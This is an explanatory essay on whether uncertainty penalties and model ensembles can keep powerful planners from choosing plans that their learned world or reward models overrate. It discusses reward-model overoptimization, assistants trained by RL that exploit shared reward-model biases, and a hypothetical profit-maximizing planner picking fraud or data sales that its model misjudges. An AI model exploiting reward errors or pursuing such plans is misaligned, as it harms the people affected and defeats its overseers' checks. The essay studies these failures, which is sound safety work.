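# Whether uncertainty penalties can protect superhuman planners pursuing open-ended goals

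## Planning with a learned model, and what an uncertainty penalty does

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of a plan whose predictions rest on little data. Engineers apply it to artificial agents that predict the results of many possible plans and carry out the one with the best predicted result. They do this because an agent that always takes the best-looking plan tends to take one that looks good partly because of prediction errors.

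The *planner* is the part of the agent that searches over possible action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted result. It makes these predictions with a *world model*, which may be learned or assumed. The term has a narrow meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to collect reward. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it there as a model that takes the current state of the environment and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward. Feeding each predicted state back in as the next starting point gives a *rollout*, an imagined future for a whole plan. MuZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at several games by planning this way with a model it had learned, without access to the rules.

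Sometimes the reward itself has to be learned. No formula measures whether a written answer is helpful, so developers of language models collect human judgements of answers and train a *learned reward model* to predict them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest way to search with such a model, best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward. This method doesn't predict future events, but it still searches for a high learned score, so what follows about overrated plans also applies to overrated answers.

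### One search, step by step

The cross-entropy method is a common way to search for plans. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use it on a task called Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block until it matches a target position. Their planner starts from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over action sequences, centred on zero, and goes through four steps:

1. Sample 300 candidate plans from the distribution. Each plan covers 25 time steps.
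2. Rank them. The world model predicts where each plan ends, and the planner measures how far that predicted end state lies from the goal.
3. Refit the distribution. The planner keeps the 30 plans that come closest and resets the mean and spread of the distribution to match theirs.
4. Repeat for up to 30 rounds. The mean of the last distribution is the plan.

The agent therefore imagines up to 9,000 futures before choosing a plan. It then carries out the plan, observes where the block ended up and searches again.

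*Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes the method as treating the world model as a black box, using only its outputs. A false prediction therefore affects planning as much as a true one. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that an odd shove will slide the block into place. Plans with that shove rank high, the refit moves the distribution towards them, and the next round samples more of them. Nothing in the loop checks the prediction against the real block until the agent acts.

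Choosing a plan because the model overrates it is called *model exploitation*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists it among the common failures of learned models and gives its symptom as "Great imagined return, poor real return". Frequent replanning limits the damage because each new search starts from a real observation. Maes and colleagues recommend it because prediction errors accumulate over long rollouts. They also point out that the cross-entropy method may not find the best available plan. This weakness also limits exploitation, since a poor search misses many of the model's mistakes.

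### Why the winning plan disappoints

Random error alone can cause model exploitation, without anything as peculiar as the odd shove. Suppose 100 plans all have a true value of zero, and the model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The model is unbiased about every plan, but the planner picks the one with the highest score. According to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 100 such scores averages 2.51, so the planner expects about 2.5 from a plan whose true value is zero.

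The gap grows slowly as the planner searches more plans. For 10 plans it is 1.54. The approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.2 for a thousand plans and 4.9 for a million. The slow growth depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. There is no guarantee that they are as rare in a learned world model.

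Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect in business decisions. They give an example with three options whose estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, and they revised the figures in their *Correction to* the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007). If the options are equally good, the winner falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall drops to 0.54 if their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 at three standard deviations, because a clearly better option tends to win on merit. The problem arises when errors are large compared with the real differences between plans, as in a search over thousands of near-identical candidates.

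Even a very good model may not stop a planner from overestimating the value of the plan it chooses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from the journal *Management Science*. All but two estimated the benefit of a chosen policy in a way that invites this bias. Papers in this literature commonly defend such estimates by arguing, among other things, that their models are accurate, stable and well calibrated. Bastani and colleagues prove that large spurious benefits can appear even when all of the common defences hold. The predicted value of a planner's chosen plan is therefore poor evidence of its actual value, because the planner used that prediction to choose it.

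### Measuring what the model does not know

A penalty would not change the ranking of the 100 plans above, because their errors are all the same size and it would lower every score by the same amount. Real errors vary in size. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) explains that a learned model becomes less accurate the further a plan strays from the training data, and that a search without a penalty may exploit the regions where the model is less accurate.

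In a modified example, 50 plans are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.2, and 50 are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 1. All are still worth zero. The best-looking unfamiliar plan scores about 2.25 on average and the best-looking familiar one about 0.45, so the planner almost always picks an unfamiliar plan. Subtracting three times the standard deviation of its error from each plan's score lowers these averages to about −0.75 and −0.15. The planner then picks a familiar plan roughly nine times in ten, and its unpenalised estimate of that plan is too high by less than half a point on average. This is the intended effect of a penalty, but the calculation uses the true standard deviation of each plan's errors, which a real agent has to estimate.

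An uncertainty penalty also has to target the right kind of uncertainty. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge and would vanish with unlimited data. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is chance in the world itself. After a million rolls of a fair die, a model can have the odds exactly right and still be unable to predict the next roll. If someone brings out a second die that may be loaded, the model still has to learn its odds. Only the second case gives a reason to distrust the model. An agent may also have reasons to avoid gambles at known odds, but those depend on its goals. Chua and colleagues also warn that a single network trained to predict the spread of outcomes captures only aleatoric uncertainty, and that its predicted spread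 can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data.

The usual remedy is an *ensemble*, several models trained for the same task. Chua and colleagues train five networks, each on its own random resample of the data. Where data are plentiful the networks have all fitted much the same facts, so their predictions are close together. Far from the data little constrains them and they tend to drift apart. Their disagreement then serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Bista gives a standard formula for M models, where f_m(s, a) is the next state that model m predicts for action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the average of those predictions:

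u(s, a) = (1/M) · Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

This is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the largest distance between the predictions of any two members of an ensemble. Its four networks differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data.

### Three forms of penalty

With an estimate of uncertainty in hand, the most direct use is to subtract it. Yu and colleagues replace the predicted reward r(s, a) at every step with

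r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. (They prove that the penalised total is a lower bound on the true one, provided that u really does bound the model's error.) Coste and colleagues do the same for reward models, subtracting λ times the variance of the ensemble's scores from their mean.

The worst-case version has no λ. It gives each option the lowest score that any member of the ensemble assigns to it:

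R(q, a) = minimum over i of R_i(q, a)

where R_i is the i-th reward model, q the prompt and a the answer. Judging a plan by a low or worst-case estimate of its value across plausible models is known as *pessimism*, and an uncertainty penalty is a soft form of it.

In Kidambi and colleagues' method, when disagreement at some step passes a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward from then on. A plan that enters unfamiliar states therefore loses any reward it was predicted to gain there.

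Suppose five reward models score answer A at 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, and all five score answer B at 4.5. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so a system that relies on the average returns A because of one outlying score. Each of the three rules can prevent this. The variance for A is 4, so with λ at 0.5 its penalised score is 3, and B wins. B also wins on the worst case, 4.5 to 4. A cut-off of 3 on the gap between the highest and lowest scores would rule out A, whose gap is 5. But if all five models wrongly scored A at 9, a *shared error*, their disagreement would be zero and A would win under every rule.

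Yu and colleagues favour the soft version because it lets an agent take a few uncertain steps on the way back to familiar states, whereas a hard cut-off would end the plan. Coste and colleagues like the worst-case version because it has nothing to tune, but they concede that its caution can reduce performance.

The idea does not depend on the ensemble or the training setup. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) applies a penalty directly within the cross-entropy method. Each plan is penalized by the reconstruction error of every state it is predicted to pass through, which serves as a signal of unfamiliarity. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the subtraction used by Yu and colleagues to train controllers for real robots from recorded data.

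### Planners stronger than people

Uncertainty penalties improve results on the usual measures. Kidambi and colleagues tested theirs on simulated robots that learn to run and hop from recorded data, and it matched or beat the best earlier results in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. Without the penalty, performance on three of the four robots could improve for a few hundred training steps and then fall quickly, a sign of model exploitation. Coste and colleagues had a system choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality. Ensembles raised the quality of the final choice by about 30 per cent over single reward models, and by about 75 per cent when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

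The same protection might or might not hold for a far stronger planner with a less bounded task. A *superhuman planner* here means one that finds plans people could neither devise nor check. MuZero meets only half of this definition. It finds moves that its opponents would not have found, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

An *open-ended goal* has no point of completion, and new kinds of plan keep bringing gains. Increasing a company's profits is one such goal, since profits have no fixed maximum. In Push-T, by contrast, no plan can score any higher once the block matches its target. Maes and colleagues also draw each starting point and goal from the same recorded run, so the data already contain a way to get from one to the other, and an agent can succeed without doing anything very new. When an agent trying to increase profits runs out of familiar improvements, further gains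 have to come from products, contracts or ways of influencing people that appear in no record. A penalty based on unfamiliarity should fall hardest on these.

Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of whether an uncertainty penalty can keep a superhuman planner with an open-ended goal from acting on plans that its model badly overrates, while still leaving it able to do something useful. The scores are mostly averages, so a penalty that prevents most bad plans counts as a success, but outside the simulator a single bad plan may be impossible to undo. Experimenters also have a true score, or a stand-in for one, to measure results against. Coste and colleagues used such a stand-in to find that λ = 0.5 performed best and that many other values also did well. No such score exists for plans that nobody can check, so the designers would have to set the strength of the penalty in advance.

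## What a penalty guarantees if its uncertainty estimate is right

Yu and colleagues show how to set λ before the agent has acted, using the largest possible reward and the weight the agent gives to the future. The strongest general argument for uncertainty penalties is that, with this λ, the paper's lower bound on a plan's expected return holds for any planner, including one far stronger than people, as long as the uncertainty estimate is never smaller than the model's true error.

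### Deriving the bound

The result concerns policies, which are rules for picking an action in every state. A fixed plan is also a policy if the state includes the time. A policy's *return* is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to the distant future. The world model and the real world have the same reward function but may differ in how likely each next state is. The derivation limits how far the predicted return can exceed the real one:

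1. Imagine runs that start in the model and finish in the real world. Let W_j be the expected return when the first j steps follow the model and all later steps follow reality. W_0 is then the real return, and W_j approaches the predicted return as j grows. The gap between the two is the sum of all the differences W_{j+1} − W_j.
2. Compare two neighbouring runs. They differ only in whether the model or the real world supplies the state after step j, and both continue in the real world from there. If V(s′) is the real return from state s′ onwards, the difference is γ^{j+1} times the expected value of G(s, a), where G is the average of V over the model's next states minus its average over the real ones.
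3. Limit the harm that one wrong step can do. If every reward lies between 0 and r_max, V cannot exceed r_max/(1 − γ), the return from collecting the largest reward forever. Let d(s, a) be the *total variation distance* between the predicted and real next states, which is the most by which they can differ in the probability of any event. Then G is at most d(s, a) · r_max/(1 − γ).
4. Put the uncertainty estimate in place of the error. Nobody can compute d without knowing the real world, but any u(s, a) that is at least as large as d(s, a) will do.

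Adding up the steps gives

real return ≥ predicted return − λ · E[Σ γ^t · u(s_t, a_t)], with λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the return under the penalised reward r − λu. Its expectation runs over imagined states, so the agent can work it out without acting. (Yu and colleagues allow rewards from −r_max to r_max. With this definition of distance, the constant should then be twice as large.)

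A second result limits how much the agent gives up. Suppose a familiar policy really earns 60 and its total penalty is 3. The model may underrate it by up to 3, and the penalty takes off another 3, so its penalised score is at least 54. The agent picks the policy with the highest penalised score, so its choice also scores at least 54, and the real return can't be lower than that score. Since errors should be small on behaviour that the data cover well, the agent should do about as well as whoever produced the data, or better. Kidambi and colleagues prove a similar bound for their method with the HALT state, and show that no method restricted to a fixed dataset can improve on it in the worst case.

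### Why the planner's strength drops out

In the earlier example with 100 worthless plans, the search picked out the ones whose scores were too high. That can't happen here because the bound holds for every policy at once, so there are no overrated policies to find. The derivation doesn't depend on the number of plans or the quality of the search.

The guarantee places a very demanding condition on u, which must be at least as large as the model's error in every situation that a candidate plan can reach. If u met this condition for 99.9 per cent of plans, a search over a million plans would still include about a thousand for which it failed. Yu and colleagues do not claim to meet the condition in practice. They use the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts as u, admit that this has no theoretical guarantee, and choose λ by trial. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization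 with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) points out that poor estimates often harm performance.

The reward function also has to be right. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the methods of Yu and colleagues and of Kidambi and colleagues both assume a known reward function. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the predicted next state, so that u also has to cover errors in the reward. This helps with a reward that the agent has learned imprecisely, but not with one that measures the wrong thing. If an agent's reward is reported profit, and its model correctly predicts that a fraud will raise reported profit, the fraud carries no penalty.

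The guarantee also concerns only expected return, which can be excellent even for a policy with a 1 per cent chance of ruin. If the model estimates that chance correctly, there is again nothing to penalise. Bounded rewards make this worse by limiting how heavily ruin can count. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the worst possible disaster is a reward of zero from then on.

### Small errors over long horizons

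The horizon affects the bound twice, through λ and through the sum over time steps. Suppose the model misplaces 0.001 of the probability at every step. With a discount factor of γ, the total penalty is then 0.001 · γ/(1 − γ) of the maximum return, which is 0.9 per cent when γ is 0.9 and 99.9 per cent when γ is 0.999.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the real loss cannot be quite that large, because the usual calculation counts the same probability as going astray more than once. They instead track the overlap between the predicted and real futures. With a one-step error of e, at least a share 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − e)^t remains after t steps. The largest possible loss is then γe/(1 − γ + γe) of the maximum return.

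| Discount factor | Rough horizon in steps | Penalty under Yu and colleagues' bound | Largest possible loss (Lobel and Parr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1,000% | 91% |

Lobel and Parr also give an example that reaches the limit, resembling a machine that earns one unit per step. The model predicts that it will run forever, but it has a one in a thousand chance of breaking permanently at each step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives almost no weight to anything after the first few dozen steps, so the mistake barely matters. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent expects 1,000 units and gets about 500.

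At this discount factor, Yu and colleagues' bound gives the designers no new information. Even a plan that the model predicts will earn the maximum reward at every step has a penalised score of about zero, and the designers already knew that its return couldn't be negative. The tighter bound still gives some assurance, but with a one-step error of 0.001 it guarantees at most about 1,000 steps' worth of reward, however little the agent discounts the future. To keep the possible loss to 1 per cent at a discount factor of 0.999, the one-step error would have to be about one in 100,000.

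This is a serious problem for open-ended goals, where much of the value lies far ahead. For a company's ten-year plan with daily steps and no discounting, Lobel and Parr's bound for a fixed number of steps allows a loss of up to 73 per cent with the same error of 0.001. Longer steps would mean fewer of them, but predicting a month ahead is harder than predicting a day ahead. The designers could instead choose a low discount factor, but the agent would then ignore most of the goal's value.

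These figures are worst cases. They assume that every error reduces reward as much as possible and that the agent never recovers, whereas real errors often cancel out. Yu and colleagues describe an alternative bound for worlds in which a small error in the predicted state makes only a small difference to later rewards. It replaces r_max/(1 − γ) with a limit on how fast the value changes between nearby states. For example, a robot whose foot lands a millimetre from the predicted spot can usually correct its next step. But Yu and colleagues concede that this assumption is generally impossible to verify in their setting. It would fail wherever a slight difference decides something irreversible, such as whether a regulator approves a product.

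### Results with recorded data

Yu and colleagues came close to testing how much a correct uncertainty estimate would help. In a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, they replaced their heuristic estimate with the model's actual prediction error, which they could compute from the simulator. On a running task, the average return was 6,406 with the heuristic and 6,984 with the true error. On a jumping task, it was 4,017 with the heuristic and 3,819 with the true error. The heuristic was imperfect, but using the true error instead made little difference on these tasks.

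Removing the penalty made no difference to running (6,409), but the average return for jumping fell to −981, and returns varied enormously between runs. The recorded data came from robots trained only to run, so the jumping agent had to rely on predictions about unfamiliar movements. The penalty also helped a four-legged robot that had data on running straight ahead and had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. It averaged 2,531 with the penalty, slightly above the best recorded run, and 19 without it. The penalty was not enough for larger departures from the data. At 60 degrees, the penalised agent earned less than half the return of the best recorded run, and at 90 degrees its average return was negative.

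In results from 2020, the penalised method beat its unpenalised counterpart on 11 of 12 standard combinations of robot and dataset, and had the best average of all the methods on six. Researchers have since applied the method to more realistic robots.

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), another version of the robot study mentioned earlier, reports the effect of varying λ for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The ensemble's disagreement rose in step with its prediction error as rollouts got longer. With λ at 0.5 or less, the trained policies earned high imagined rewards but failed badly outside the model, often colliding with things or failing to walk at all. With λ at 2 or more, the robot mostly stood still. A value of 1 worked. A walking policy trained on about an hour of recordings from the real robot then ran successfully on the hardware.

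Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, rebuilt this setup with their own data and tested the trained policies in a simulator. A larger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward, as Li and colleagues had also found. This is expected from the bound, since penalised policies stay where the model is accurate. But the larger penalty also lowered the imagined reward, so a narrow gap alone does not show that a policy succeeds. A robot that stands still is easy to predict, and Li and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty produces one. In their experiment, a factor of four separated penalties that were too weak from those that were too strong.

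### Learning where to trust the model

Some recent methods stop using the model where its uncertainty is high, rather than subtracting a penalty. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bound in which the possible overestimate depends on the length of the rollouts and the worst model error in the region where the agent uses the model. Shorter rollouts reduce the possible overestimate but can make the agent short-sighted, so the method restricts the region instead. It ends a rollout when the ensemble's uncertainty at a single step passes one threshold, or when the uncertainty accumulated over the rollout passes another. The paper assumes that the networks have enough capacity to represent the real dynamics and that the ensemble is unbiased inside the trusted region. This approach therefore depends on the quality of the uncertainty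 estimate as much as a penalty does.

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, used it to teach the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that is hard to control, to race round a track. They began with one minute of data of a person steering it, then let the robot alternate between practising in its model and driving on the track. After 11 minutes of real driving, it averaged 0.5 metres per second, against 0.15 for the existing controller. It had also learned to slide through fast corners, which the existing controller did not do. Caution about the model evidently doesn't rule out new behaviour when the agent can keep collecting data. However, this was a single training run on one fixed track, and there was no comparison run on the robot without the uncertainty limits.

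*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of model to prevent failures during learning. It trained a filter that replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that should keep the agent away from both failures and uncertain regions. The filter was tested on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and walking on two legs, with ten runs each. It cut failures at least a hundredfold compared with established methods, and the cart task had at most one failure per run. A version without the filter earned more reward but failed far more often.

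The filter's protection carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate inside the trusted region. It also covers only a limited number of steps. Eisele and colleagues explain that they can't make any claim about an infinite horizon because random disturbances in their setting have no upper limit. This is a large gap for an agent with an open-ended goal, which might run for as long as its owners allow.

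The horizons in these experiments are very short. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.02 seconds, which gives a horizon of about two seconds. Yu and colleagues mostly used imagined rollouts of one to five steps. Tests on longer tasks are less encouraging. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), a method that imagined long futures one step at a time did not do meaningfully better than a method without a model.

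The robots' models also track few variables. ANYmal D's model predicts 45 numbers, such as joint positions and speeds. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe uncertainty estimation as underexplored for models that compress camera images into an internal state, and a model of markets or people would have to cover far more than a camera sees. Failures in these tests also did little harm. The Wheelbot and the simulated cart enlarged their trusted regions by acting in the environment and adding the results to their data. A company can learn about small price changes this way, but it can't try a merger many times and undo the ones that go wrong.

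## Errors that every model in the ensemble shares

Yu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover plans where the ensemble's disagreement is smaller than its error. Errors that every model shares are the extreme case, because they cause no disagreement and so no penalty.

Suppose a chain of cafés trains five models on its sales records to predict the profit from new plans, and the planner considers these:

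- **Doubling all prices.** The records contain only small price changes. Two models predict a profit and three a loss, so the penalty is large.
- **Doubling the staff on every shift.** In the records, shifts with more staff sell more, because managers add staff on busy days. All five models learn that extra staff bring in customers, and all overrate the plan by about the same amount.
- **Selling customers' purchase histories to advertisers.** The result depends on whether a regulator fines the company. None of the models has a variable for regulators, so all five count the advertisers' payments and predict a profit.

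Only the price plan gets a large penalty. The staffing plan involves a shared error that better data could correct, for instance from a trial that adds staff to shifts at random. The advertising plan involves an *unknown unknown*, and more sales records wouldn't help because no setting of the models' parameters can represent the possibility of a fine.

### Splitting the error in two

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what an ensemble can do about shared errors. They study judges, which are models that score answers, but the same mathematics applies to models that score plans. For a given prompt, the score that judge j gives to answer a is

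r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)

where q(a) is the true quality, b_j is a constant that makes the judge generous or harsh on this prompt, and e_j(a) is an error that varies between answers and averages zero. The constant can't change which answer wins, so only e_j matters to the choice. In the simplest case it has two independent parts:

e_j(a) = c(a) + u_j(a)

The shared part c is the same for every judge, and the individual part u_j differs. If the individual parts are independent and have the same variance, then for J judges

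variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. Adding judges shrinks the individual part of the first formula towards zero but leaves Var(c) untouched. The second formula doesn't contain c at all, since a shared error moves every score and the average by the same amount.

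If five judges have errors with variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, half of the variance is shared, and their average has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. The average of five independent judges would have an error variance of 0.2. In general, J judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is 1.67 in this example. Even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones.

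| Correlation between five judges | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The judges in the table are all equally accurate individually, but the ensemble whose judges disagree least has the least reliable average. A designer who treated low disagreement as a sign of reliability would therefore choose the worst of the three ensembles.

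Searching makes the remaining error matter more. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the system picks the best of K answers by average score, and the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, then the average overrates the chosen answer by at most

√(2 · v · ln K)

in expectation, apart from the constants b_j. Here v is the error variance of the average. With v = 0.6, the limit is about 2.9 for a thousand candidates and 4.1 for a million, in units of one judge's standard deviation. An unlimited number of equally correlated judges would lower the second figure only to 3.7, whereas five independent ones would lower it to 2.4. These are upper limits. For independent, normally distributed errors the largest error averages about 2.5 among a thousand candidates and 3.8 among a million. The true quality lost by choosing the wrong candidate can be up to twice the limit.

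In this model, a penalty can't reduce the shared part of the error, because disagreement about an answer is statistically independent of c. With real errors, both parts could grow as plans become less familiar, and disagreement would then be an indirect sign of shared error. Li and colleagues' robot is an encouraging example, since its ensemble's disagreement rose in step with its prediction error. But they could establish this only by comparing the predictions with what happened.

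### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared part

More sophisticated statistics don't remove the need for that comparison. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based only on the judges' scores can identify the shared error. Each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and the judge's error. If we add any function h(a) that averages zero over the answers to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, the shared error changes but the scores stay the same.

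Suppose five judges all give a short answer 4 and a long answer 5. The long answer may be one point better, or both may be worth 4.5, with every judge marking the short one half a point too low and the long one half a point too high. Both cases produce the same scores and zero disagreement, so the designers need either an outside measurement of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise to tell them apart.

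One such assumption is that contradictory statements cannot both be true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give two language models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which statement is true. The rate of such cases is a lower limit on how often the two models accept the same falsehood.

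The limit can be far below the true rate of shared errors. In the paper's illustration, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs but contradict themselves in only 6 of those. In the other 4 they also reject the true statement, which looks the same as a correct verdict. On three datasets, after Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' bias towards answering yes, between 8 and 37 per cent of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the method could certify only 2 to 11 per cent. It works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a designer would want to use. The café's models would pass such a test because they consistently favour extra staff.

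### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues reported some of the best results for uncertainty penalties, using five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. With a quarter of the training labels wrong, they picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. The true score eventually fell when they ranked answers by the models' average score, but not when they applied the penalty or used the lowest of the five scores. They also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. The penalty then reduced the problem, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

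However, the experiment was well suited to ensembles because a larger reward model supplied the training labels and the wrong labels were chosen at random. When people label the data, their mistakes often follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, and every member of an ensemble can learn it.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human judgements. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch five times at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The models did about equally well on held-out data similar to their training data. But when two models pretrained with different seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

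In a test on summarising Reddit posts, reward models chose summaries, and a larger reward model scored them against the original system's. The chosen summary scored higher in 85.3 per cent of cases when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90 per cent for one whose members also differed in pretraining. Penalising disagreement added little to this benefit from diversity. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as also subtracting the standard deviation, though the penalty had a slight advantage among the smaller models.

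Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that every member shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, it wrote about 50 per cent of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human data. In a second task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models, including those with different pretraining, gave higher scores to outputs with these changes. The human raters had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries and no clear preference for lists. The paper's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

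A recent test on school maths problems also found no clear benefit from the penalty. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 problems. The chosen answer was correct in 10.8 per cent of cases with an uncertainty penalty and in 10.0 per cent with a plain average, a difference well within the margin of error. With the best single judge, it was correct in 7.5 per cent. The test could have missed a modest benefit, because the small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3 per cent of the time.

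### Correlated errors between language models

Models from different companies can also share errors, though they might be expected to err more independently than the members of these ensembles, which had much in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in over 99 per cent of the cases where both were wrong.

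Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

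similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between models on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy and 1 is complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Language models used as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. The study used multiple-choice questions and can't show what causes the similarity.

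If the trend continues, a superhuman planner would have to rely on models that share more of their remaining errors. Those models would also make fewer errors in total, so the planner could still be better off.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise error correlations don't determine how often all the models in an ensemble fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. All three might fail together on a quarter of the questions, or never, depending on how often the third fails when the other two both do. Chen also measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed together on 5.2 per cent of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. The figure rests on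 only 17 problems, and the plausible range for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.4.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the formula above, they were worth 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72 per cent of 1,000 items, where the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. A rule that accepted an answer only when all nine models agreed would have accepted 319 answers, 29 of them wrong.

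A system that acted only on unanimous verdicts would therefore have cut its error rate from 28 to 9 per cent, while abstaining on two-thirds of the items. A strong uncertainty penalty works in roughly this way. But nine independent judges of this accuracy would have been wrong on only about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous verdicts. A search for plans with high scores and low disagreement would also favour errors that all the judges share, so the error rate among the plans it selects may be higher than 9 per cent.

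### When the spread reflects the training settings

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, questions whether disagreement measures ignorance. His main example has a hidden coin and two places to make observations. Each observation at the first place is a fresh coin toss unrelated to the hidden coin, while an observation at the second shows the hidden coin itself. No amount of data from the first place helps predict what the second will show, but a single observation at the second would reveal it.

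He trained eight small networks on many such problems, with a new hidden coin each time and a little noise in what the second place shows. Without access to the hidden coin, a network's best prediction at the second place is always 50 per cent. All eight networks learned this prediction during training, and their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035. The true epistemic uncertainty, measured in the same units, stayed at 0.368, so disagreement became a worse measure of it as the networks' predictions improved.

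The networks' prediction of 50 per cent is correct given the information available to them, but it doesn't distinguish missing information from chance. A penalty based on disagreement would allow a bet on the hidden coin as readily as a bet on an ordinary coin toss, and a penalty on the total spread of outcomes would discourage both. Young's theorem covers networks trained across many problems, including those that learn from examples in their input, but not the usual ensemble trained once on a single dataset.

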